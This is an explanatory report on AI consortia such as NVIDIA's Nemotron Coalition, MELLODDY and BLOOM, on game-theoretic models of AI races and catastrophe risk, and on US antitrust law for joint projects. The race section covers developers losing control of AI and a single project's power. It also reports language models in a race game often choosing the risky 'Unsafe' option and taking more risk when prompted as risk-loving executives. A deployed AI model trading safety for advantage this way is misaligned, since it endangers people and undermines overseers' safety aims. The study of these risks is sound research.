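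## AI consortia so far and what they have built

On March 16, 2026, NVIDIA announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which eight AI companies would help it build an open general-purpose model. NVIDIA is pretraining the base model with the French developer Mistral AI and supplies the compute through its DGX Cloud service. The other seven members are meant to help mainly with post-training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, would supply evaluation data from real use, and LangChain would contribute experience with agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Black Forest Labs specializes in images and video, and Sarvam in Indian languages. The remaining members are Perplexity, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

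NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact page from August 2026, notes that the announcement describes what members "may contribute" and does not list binding commitments. According to Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents*, four more companies joined in June: H Company, NAVER Cloud, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. Cybersecurity companies had joined by December.

### What the coalition has released

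Nearly nine months after the launch, the joint base model isn't out. Mistral wrote on October 21 that the partners were still developing it. NVIDIA expects to release Super, the first model in the resulting Nemotron 4 family, in early 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) relays a report of a trillion-parameter version, so a larger model may follow.

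NVIDIA credits the coalition with contributions to Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model it released in June 2026. But NVIDIA had announced Ultra in December 2025, three months before the coalition existed, so members probably influenced only the later stages of training.

Ultra was the best American open model at the time, but not the best open model overall. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that it scored about 48 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 53.9 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. On a test of coding agents, it completed 54% of tasks and Kimi completed 67%. It came closer to the top in following instructions, scoring 81.4% against 83.3% for xAI's proprietary Grok 4.3. It also generated text about three times as fast as Kimi.

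The best proprietary models were further ahead. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October, the best downloadable model trailed the leader by 26 points, so Ultra was at least that far behind. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Super the same month. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that it solved 51.78% of the problems on a software-engineering test, more than Ultra, while using less than a quarter as many parameters at a time. In early December, by Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo trailed the proprietary frontier by about six months, and NVIDIA's models were at least as far behind.

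The coalition's two main builders also continue to work separately. Mistral trained its own trillion-parameter model, Large 4, on 3,800 NVIDIA chips in its European data centres and published the weights in October. So far the joint project is an additional expense for both companies and has not produced the savings of training one model instead of two.

### Why a chip maker pays

NVIDIA vice president Kari Briski said at the launch that most organizations can't afford to build frontier models alone (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That explains why the other members joined, but not why NVIDIA pays for so much of the project.

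In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, Catanzaro, who helps lead NVIDIA's Nemotron work, called the project a business decision, not charity, and gave two reasons for it. First, NVIDIA has to know what computations future AI models will need before it can design chips for them, and its customers keep the most useful details secret, so it trains its own models to find out. Second, it expects to sell more systems whenever AI use grows, whoever makes the models.

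The project can therefore survive even if other members contribute little. The same motive influences what NVIDIA builds. It trained Ultra in a compact 4-bit number format that its newest chips are designed to process quickly. NVIDIA says it aims for the most accuracy per unit of compute rather than the top of the rankings. It also sells chips to leading AI developers, so it does not need the coalition's model to beat theirs.

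The other members are exposed if NVIDIA's interests change. This could happen because NVIDIA risks competing with its own customers, and Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay on consortia adds two other possible reasons. The largest AI developers might design their own chips, which would cut the profits that pay for Nemotron. Or the project might be so successful that NVIDIA keeps its chips for itself and builds a closed superintelligent model.

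Members could keep any weights NVIDIA had already published, but they might be unable to make the next model. NVIDIA can end the licence for its main pretraining datasets on 30 days' notice, after which users have 14 days to delete every copy, though most of its post-training data carries a permissive licence.

Combining projects was also hard within NVIDIA itself. Catanzaro recalled that its teams used to build overlapping models and datasets without coordinating, which multiplied the number of chips the company needed. Bringing the teams together took a while.

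### Lambert's case for a consortium

Lambert expects the number of companies publishing near-frontier models to shrink. Training costs keep rising, and a company that gives away its best model loses revenue it could use to train the next one. Lambert doubts that Chinese start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax can keep paying these costs. More businesses are depending on open models, and he argues that they will have to fund a replacement together when their suppliers start to disappear.

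Splitting the cost among ten or fifty firms makes membership affordable, but it also weakens each firm's reason to pay. If the model costs $3 billion, a firm that leaves a group of fifty saves $60 million and can still download almost the same model, because the budget falls by only 2%. Lambert shows why companies would want a consortium to exist, but not that enough of them would pay for it.

Companies haven't stopped releasing open models yet either. Mistral, Moonshot AI and Amazon all published large ones between late October and early December 2026. Lambert expects the change to take years, so these releases don't refute him, but they let potential members put off deciding whether to join a consortium.

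Lambert himself doubts whether a project that has to please everybody can train a good model. NVIDIA's experience with Nemotron 3.5 Super suggests that the answer depends on what the members want. The company devoted a tenth of one training stage to text in Indian languages. Scores on five Indian-language tests rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, and NVIDIA found no loss in English. A later stage improved the model's software engineering but badly damaged its handling of very long documents. NVIDIA needed another round of training to raise the model's score on a long-document test from 33.5 to 81.0.

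A consortium could probably add languages for its members without much argument. But when one member's improvement harms another's product, someone has to decide how much of the budget to spend on fixing the damage.

Consortium members could divide the work of post-training by using NVIDIA's method. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how the company trained more than ten specialist models, each for a different field. The main model then attempted tasks in each field while the relevant specialist graded its output piece by piece. Each consortium member could train the specialist for its own business, and a single team could combine the specialists. The members would still have to agree on how much weight to give each one.

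### Ten drug companies and a shared network

The clearest success among AI consortia is a much smaller European project called MELLODDY. From 2019 to 2022, ten competing drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, trained models together to predict from a molecule's structure how it would behave in laboratory tests, for example whether it would be toxic. Each company had decades of test results that it would never show a competitor.

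The project split each company's neural network into two parts. All ten companies shared the lower layers, or trunk, which turned a description of a molecule into features useful for prediction. Each company kept its upper layers, or head, in-house and used them to turn those features into predictions for its own tests. In each round, every company used its own data to calculate how the trunk should change, then masked its update so that the central server could read only the sum of all ten updates. The companies didn't have to tell each other which tests they ran.

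The combined data covered more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules. All ten companies got better predictions than they could alone, but the gains were modest. By the project's own figures, the shared models were about 4% better at sorting active molecules from inactive ones, and could make confident predictions for about 10% more new kinds of molecule. They improved more at predicting safety and how the body processes a drug. Adding data kept improving the models, though by less each time.

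The companies had several reasons to agree. They sell medicines rather than models, so sharing a model's trunk couldn't start a price war over it. Better safety predictions help a company drop a bad drug candidate early without revealing anything about its good ones. The project cost only €18.4 million, of which the EU paid about €8 million. Since 2025, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other drug companies have used a similar approach to improve a model of how drugs bind to proteins.

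For AI developers, the trunk would correspond to a pretrained model and the heads to each firm's post-training. But a chatbot company's customers pay for much of what the trunk can do, so MELLODDY is a better precedent for banks or hospitals that want to use a shared model than for Anthropic and OpenAI.

### BLOOM

BLOOM, released in July 2022, was the first very large language model from an open collaboration. More than a thousand researchers took part in BigScience, a year-long workshop coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face. They trained BLOOM for about three and a half months on 384 chips in a French public supercomputer, with a compute grant worth roughly €3 million. The model had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

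BLOOM can be compared unusually fairly with single-firm models because OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B were almost the same size and took a similar amount of compute. When Stanford University tested all three on multiple-choice exam questions in English, GPT-3 got 42% right, OPT 32% and BLOOM 30%. Guessing would give 25%. BLOOM was well behind GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced two years earlier, but so was OPT, which was also built by a single company.

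Some of BLOOM's weakness in English came from a deliberate choice to make only about 30% of its training text English. The model was also too large for the amount of text it was trained on, about two tokens per parameter. In late March 2022, a few weeks after BLOOM's training began, Google's DeepMind published evidence that about 20 tokens per parameter works much better. Its Chinchilla model used roughly one and a half times BLOOM's compute and scored 67.6% on a fuller version of the exam. Having this finding before training began would have helped BigScience far more than another few million euros of chips.

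### National programmes in Europe, South Korea and Japan

OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres, led by Charles University in Prague. It aims to build open models for all the EU's official languages and several others. Its budget is €37.4 million over three years, including €20.6 million from the EU, plus time on public supercomputers. Anthropic, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, spends more than €37.4 million on compute in half a day. In 2025 OpenEuroLLM and a related project published 38 small single-language models, mainly to test training data. OpenEuroLLM scheduled its first large multilingual models for mid-2026 and the final versions for 2028.

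South Korea makes its consortia compete. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, for a programme with a budget of about 530 billion won ($380 million). It told them to aim for 95% of the performance of the world's leading models and planned to eliminate teams until two remained. Most teams combine a lead developer with partners that don't sell rival chatbots. SK Telecom's, for example, includes a chip designer, a game company and a carmaker's software unit.

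LG came first in the opening evaluation in January 2026, for which the government used its own set of tests. On Artificial Analysis' index, LG's 236-billion-parameter K-EXAONE model scored 32, when the best proprietary models scored about 50. SK Telecom, with a 519-billion-parameter model, and Upstage, with a 102-billion-parameter model, also advanced. NC AI was eliminated because of its score.

Naver was eliminated because its model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the government wanted Korean teams to train their models from scratch. A company seeking only the best product would have had no reason to refuse a good free component. Five months later, Naver's cloud company joined the Nemotron Coalition.

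Japan has supported several approaches at once. The National Institute of Informatics runs LLM-jp, an open group of researchers from universities and companies. In December 2024 LLM-jp published a 172-billion-parameter model that beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then about two years old, on a set of Japanese tests. A separate government programme pays part of individual developers' computing costs. The new company owned by SoftBank, NEC, Sony, Honda and others is more ambitious. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned to support a domestic trillion-parameter model with about 1 trillion yen ($6 billion to $7 billion) over five years, more than 15 times the budget of the Korean programme.

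*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD website, proposes combining such efforts across borders. Countries would share the fixed cost of training a model, then each run it for its own citizens and companies. The essay cites planned European sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who have already moved to American companies and might not return. By the essay's figures, the United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute and China has 15%, which leaves little more than a tenth for everyone else, and much of that is already used for other work. Governments have one advantage over rival firms in that they don't need to profit from selling the shared model.

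### Money, aims and the consortium form

All the general-purpose models from these projects have trailed the best single-firm models. Lack of money alone could explain the gap for OpenEuroLLM and the Korean teams. Even if one team had received South Korea's whole programme budget, the money would have covered less than four days of Anthropic's compute spending. Nobody could expect a single firm with the same budget to reach the frontier either.

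Money doesn't explain Nemotron 3 Ultra so well. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Ultra has 55 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. NVIDIA makes the chips and could have used more of them. It chose to build a model that is cheap and fast to run, as BigScience chose to cover 46 languages and South Korea chose to exclude foreign components. These aims count for little or nothing in rankings based mainly on English-language reasoning and coding.

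The effect of organizing as a consortium is the hardest to isolate. BLOOM scored about as badly as Meta's OPT, so its large and loosely organized team wasn't an obvious handicap. Ultra provides little evidence about consortia, because NVIDIA did most of the work itself. The best evidence against consortia is that Mistral finished its own trillion-parameter model while the coalition's was still in development. This delay may mean that joint projects are slow, or only that both partners put their own models first.

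Nemotron 4 should allow a better comparison. If NVIDIA does release a trillion-parameter version, it will be about the same size as Mistral Large 4, and Mistral will have worked on both. If Nemotron 4 performs clearly better, after allowing for any difference in compute and release date, that would suggest the partners gained from working together. It wouldn't show how much the other members' data and evaluations had helped, because NVIDIA is also changing the model's architecture.

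## How a consortium changes the race and its risks

A consortium would also affect how carefully its members and rivals develop AI. Firms that pool their research have fewer rivals, but they may move faster, which leaves less time for safety work. Economists and AI researchers have modelled both effects, mostly for future AI that could cause a catastrophe if its developers lost control of it.

### The original race model

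*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and more safety makes it slower. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

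A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The value *e*, called enmity in the paper, measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, which is worth *se*ε/μ to it. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The two balance when

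*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. Extra teams lower *s* because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless.

The table shows the chance of a disaster for different numbers of teams and amounts of information, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
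|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from three teams to two lowers the risk in every column, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Joint projects may also reduce enmity. With three teams, halving enmity (*e*) lowers the three figures to 0%, 25% and 32%. But merging may not help if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

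A consortium of followers could make the race more dangerous. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If *e* is 1 and two followers cut the leader's lead from 0.5 to 0.2 by pooling their work, the chance that the leader causes a disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

In this model, each team decides only once, and a merged team is no more capable than the teams it replaces. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the model leaves out teams' reasons for investing in the race.

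### Why a shared frontier slows firms down

Gan's model, which supplied the earlier assumption about returns to compute, includes those reasons. It covers a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any firm wipes out every firm's future profits. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower firm reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at dangerous levels.

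Let *V* be the value of a month, meaning how much one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard. (A total hazard of *H* gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−*H*).) In Gan's main calibration, *V* rises as firms go faster. Racing firms therefore keep speeding up until *V* reaches a hurdle:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of firms and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or what a firm gains by getting its profits a month sooner. A firm that speeds up alone gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but adds only 1/*N* of the hazard that the whole industry would add by speeding up together. It ignores the danger to its rivals' profits. As a result, *r* becomes *Nr*.

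The second term comes from a prize for commercial leadership. Here π is the prize's share of everything the firms stand to gain, and κ measures how much a head start improves a firm's odds of winning the prize. Each firm has *N* − 1 rivals for it.

For three firms, Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, the firms would take the whole hazard into account, and none could gain a head start. The rule that maximized their joint profits would stop at *V* = *r*, or 0.25%.

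If every firm published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier. No firm could get ahead, so moving faster would not help it win the prize. There would also be only one frontier that could cause a catastrophe, so a firm that moved it forward by a month would face all the extra hazard rather than a share of it. Both reasons for racing would disappear, and the firms would choose *V* = *r* without a rule. Gan describes this as an ideal form of open source. A closed consortium should have the same effect if every competing developer belonged to it and none did private research.

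| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four or five racing firms** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| **Three racing firms** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Two racing firms** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Three firms, no prize for speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule or fully shared frontier** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

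These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing firms would spend half their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

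The row for two firms shows the three-firm race with one competitor and its chips removed, not a merger, because each firm in the model keeps its own compute when *N* changes. If two of three firms merged and kept all their chips, the merged firm would have twice the compute. By Gan's formula, it would finish in about 14 months if it still spent half on research. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that is closer to pooling because it divides a fixed stock of resources among the firms. In that model, having more firms shifts resources towards speed.

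A shared frontier slows firms less if they publish late, keep some research private or have foreign rivals. One careful firm can't reduce the risk much alone. If one of the three firms cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would bring.

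Cooperating on safety alone has a limited effect in this model. Gan calculates that if every firm raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the three leading developers would race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. The same safety effort under a common rule would bring it down to 4%. In September 2026 six companies, including these three, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers safety controls and audits but doesn't restrict how fast they develop AI.

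### A deal between two firms

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, is less reassuring about sharing. In this model, each firm's AI project grows in value, with random ups and downs, and the firm deploys its AI once the value reaches a threshold. The longer that takes, the more safety research the firm can do first. If two firms share compute, data and findings, both projects jump in value but the threshold stays the same, so the firms deploy sooner and less safely.

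Suppose two projects are each worth 100, grow continuously at 5% a month and deploy when their value reaches 200, which takes about 14 months. If they do safety research throughout, and *t* months of it make deployment safe with probability 1 − exp(−0.1*t*), the chance of an unsafe deployment is 25%. A deal that raises both starting values to 120 shortens the wait to about 10 months and raises that chance to 36%.

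Kapelko attributes the rarity of such deals to their transaction costs. Finding a partner is easy when there are only a few firms, but it is hard to work out which data and methods fit together, agree on who owns the results, write a contract without revealing secrets and check that both sides comply. In the example, the two firms gain 40 between them, so they won't make a deal that costs 45 to arrange. Kapelko's formal condition requires only that the cost exceed some fraction of the gain, but the cost must exceed the whole gain to rule out a deal.

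The proposed solution is a matchmaker that arranges deals at low cost and charges a fee. Firms will use it if the fee is lower than both the cost of a direct deal and the gain from cooperating. The matchmaker would increase the danger by making more deals possible, so Kapelko proposes setting the fee equal to the extra expected harm and spending it on safety research. For example, if a deal raises the probability of a disaster by 11 percentage points and the disaster would do 300 units of harm, the fee is 33. Firms that gain 40 from the deal would pay it. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, the fee would be 110 and they would drop the deal.

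Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to far exceed any reasonable fee. That seems doubtful for a disaster that would harm people well beyond the industry, because the fee rises with the damage. The plan also depends on finding safety research that doesn't make AI more capable. If too much of the money speeds up capabilities, more deals can't make safety research catch up.

Gan and Kapelko disagree mainly because they study different kinds of sharing. In Gan's case, every firm shares everything at once, so speed gives nobody an advantage. Kapelko's two firms share some of what they have, keep their own projects and still face competitors. Gan also averages the firms' contributions to the shared frontier instead of adding them, which leaves out any speed gained by pooling. This omission matters little when every firm belongs to the consortium, because members that want to go slowly can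 do less research, but it matters much more when members are trying to beat an outsider.

Gan's method can be extended to two firms that share a frontier while a third stays out. A head start then raises the members' chance of winning the prize at the expense of one rival instead of two. If all three firms are level and each separate frontier carries the same hazard as before, the members' hurdle is 3*r* + κπ, or 4.5% a month, roughly halfway between the hurdles under racing and under a common rule. Partial sharing therefore reduces the members' incentive to race but increases their ability to do so, and either effect could be larger.

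### Pacing without a joint project

Firms might also slow down while keeping their projects separate. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' AI stays below the threshold. Once either firm's AI goes above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time.

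A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If it slows from full speed to the pace of safety, it gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth. If its rival slows too, it gets (1 − *g*)β back. Let λ be the rate at which disaster strikes above the threshold, and suppose it is constant. When both firms start at the threshold, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the danger is too small to justify waiting, and both race.
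- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Pacing still is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 0.9 instead, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. In the middle case both firms would rather pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. They can sustain pacing if each threatens to race permanently once the other speeds up.

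That threat is weaker if firms can hide what they have built. Suppose a new model stays secret for *L* units of time before its developer deploys it. A cheating firm can race for that long before its rival notices, and it keeps the lead it has gained. With λ = 0.9, a discount rate of 3 and the other numbers as before, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, rising towards 0.417 as the delay grows. Once *L* exceeds about 0.61, cheating is worth more than pacing, and pacing breaks down. The time units don't correspond to months, so this doesn't show how much secrecy would end pacing in the real industry.

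Developers do have hidden models, such as Anthropic's unreleased ones. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track firms' internal progress, which would shorten the delay. A consortium could do the same for its members, provided they didn't also run their own secret projects.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, knowing more about rivals usually increases the danger. Teams in that model choose a safety level once and can't react later, so they learn only how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use what they learn to catch cheating and respond. Openness is therefore more likely to help if firms have already agreed to slow down.

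AI companies have started to discuss such agreements. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow down and asked the US government to mediate or at least enable cooperation on safety. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree to limit how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down is a separate question.

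### Race games with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether people behave as these models predict. About 340 people, recruited online, played companies in a two-player race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

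A winner could still lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could each expect 61 points at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

The researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that risk-averse people would play more safely, but the data supported neither prediction. An unplanned analysis suggested that players were responding to each other. If a player was level with its opponent and had just chosen Safe, its odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. After both had played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered its odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, though that result was barely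 significant. This suggests that a consortium should worry about the competitors it leaves behind, because they may take more risks to catch up.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People's strategies varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range. Telling a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

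Adding players had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. But the payoffs changed with the number of players, and there was no matching two-player race, so these trials don't really test whether fewer competitors make a race safer.

It is also unclear how well the language models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't one of the seven above. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Neither experiment included a disaster that hurt everyone, and players couldn't pool their work or sign an agreement. The results are therefore better evidence about how rivalry affects risk-taking than about what a consortium would do.

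### One project or several

The broadest possible consortium would be a single project that replaced all its competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing leaves less time for making AI safe, diverts money from safety research and encourages secrecy. A single project could avoid much of this because it could delay a model without losing customers to a competitor. *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) adds that such a project could pool resources and would give spies and thieves fewer targets.

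But ending competition between companies wouldn't necessarily end the race. Hadshar and Davidson note that teams inside one project could still race one another, and that governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems.

A Western project would still face competition from China. Hadshar and Davidson think a larger Western lead might reduce the pressure to hurry, or might push China to speed up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that other countries may see a national project as a threat and respond by racing or even starting a conflict. It considers a US-led project with allied countries as an alternative. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries are more likely to speed up when the advantage of being first outweighs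 the risks they perceive. Merging the companies within each country would leave that incentive in place.

A project's leaders may want speed even without a close competitor. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that they keep the option of giving up on building AGI quickly if they find compelling evidence that they can't do it safely, and that they plan in advance how to pause. Separate companies could adopt the same rule, but each would worry that the others would carry on.

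Whether several projects are safer than one depends partly on whether some projects could contain the failures of others. Suppose each project independently has a 20% chance of building an AI it can't control. If any such AI would cause a catastrophe, the risk is 20% with one project and 49% with three. If a single successful project could contain the others' failures, a catastrophe would require all three to fail, and the risk would be under 1%. Separate projects are also more likely to try different safety methods, but three that all rely on the same flawed method would provide little extra protection.

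The main objection to a single project is the power it would have. Customers could not switch to another supplier, and governments would have no comparable system to check its claims against. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that AI progress accelerates so much that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. Such a project could be dangerous even if it kept its AI under control, because its leaders might misuse the AI. Forethought, which published Hadshar and Davidson's analysis, summarizes their view as very uncertain but tentatively against centralizing, because of this concentration of power.

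One compromise would limit the central project to pretraining. The project would be allowed to sell only base models, which competing companies would turn into products. This would end the race to train the largest model while leaving customers a choice of products. But the companies could still race in post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress, and somebody would have to stop the project from using its most capable models for its own purposes.

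## What competition law allows

American and European law both treat joint research far more leniently than a cartel, so a project in which competitors train a model together, then each sell their own product built on a copy of the weights, would not be illegal just because they had worked together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have much more to justify in such a project than three followers would, and either group could make a lawful project unlawful by adding the wrong terms.

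In the comparison below, each follower has 5% of AI sales and each leader has 25%. These shares are invented, and the real ones would depend on how an authority defined the market.

### The Sherman Act and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

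When courts weigh an agreement's effects on competition, they usually do so in steps. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing improvement. The companies then have to show a benefit, such as a better model than any of them could build alone. The plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. If that fails, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

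The three followers would probably have a good case under competition law. Customers who disliked their products could go to the leaders, and the joint model might give the leaders a serious new competitor. The three leaders couldn't make the same case, because each can already afford a frontier model of its own. They would have to argue that pooling brings much faster progress, and explain why customers would benefit from that progress when the companies with 75% of sales all used the same model.

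Courts also look at the individual terms of a joint project. If the project reasonably needs a restriction, competitors may agree to it even when it would otherwise be unlawful. For example, a promise not to pass the weights to outsiders for a year could be needed to protect the members' investment in training. The members couldn't justify a minimum subscription price this way, because they don't need one to train a model.

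According to Felstead's work on AI safety cooperation, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. A private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times the actual loss. If a court finds that an agreement raised the price of an annual subscription by $24 for two years, and 10 million subscribers paid it, the loss is $480 million and the companies owe $1.44 billion. The plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies.

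### The research venture law

Congress reduced this risk for joint research in 1984, and for joint production in 1993, through what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). The act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, the testing of prototypes, production and the exchange of research information, so it should cover most of the work of training a model. Courts must judge a contract to carry out such a venture under the rule of reason. Felstead points out that this protection applies to contracts, so researchers who swap findings informally may not have it.

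Members can also limit the damages they might owe. To do so, they send the Justice Department and the FTC a notice within 90 days of signing that names the members and describes the venture's aims, and the government publishes a summary. After that, for conduct within the scope of the notice, a private plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. In the subscription example, this reduces the damages from $1.44 billion to $480 million, before interest and costs. Members can also recover their own legal fees if they defeat a frivolous suit.

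The NCRPA doesn't make a venture immune from antitrust law. The government can still ask a court to stop it, and members who lose a damages suit still owe actual damages. For joint production, the damages limit applies only if the main facilities are in the United States and any foreign members come from countries that treat American firms as well as their own. If a court regarded training a model for sale as production, a consortium that trained mainly in European data centres could lose that limit.

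Some conduct remains subject to ordinary antitrust law, including triple damages, even if the members describe it in their notice. This includes exchanging information about costs or prices that the venture doesn't reasonably need, agreeing to restrict how members market their products, and dividing the market. It also includes most restrictions on members' other research, unless the venture needs them to protect its secrets.

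### The guidelines withdrawn in 2024

For more than twenty years, companies could also consult guidelines on competitor collaborations that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2000. These set out "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. One covered groups with no more than 20% of the market. Another covered research projects if at least three independent rivals were doing research that could substitute for the project's.

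The three followers would have met both conditions, since they have 15% of sales and the three leaders all do comparable research. The leaders would have met neither, because they have 75% of sales and few others, if any, do research at the same level. Felstead also doubts that the zones would have helped frontier developers that wanted to cooperate with one another.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that the text relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how the law had developed (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public for ideas on new guidance, including on emerging technologies and data sharing. In November, antitrust experts were still calling for guidance on AI.

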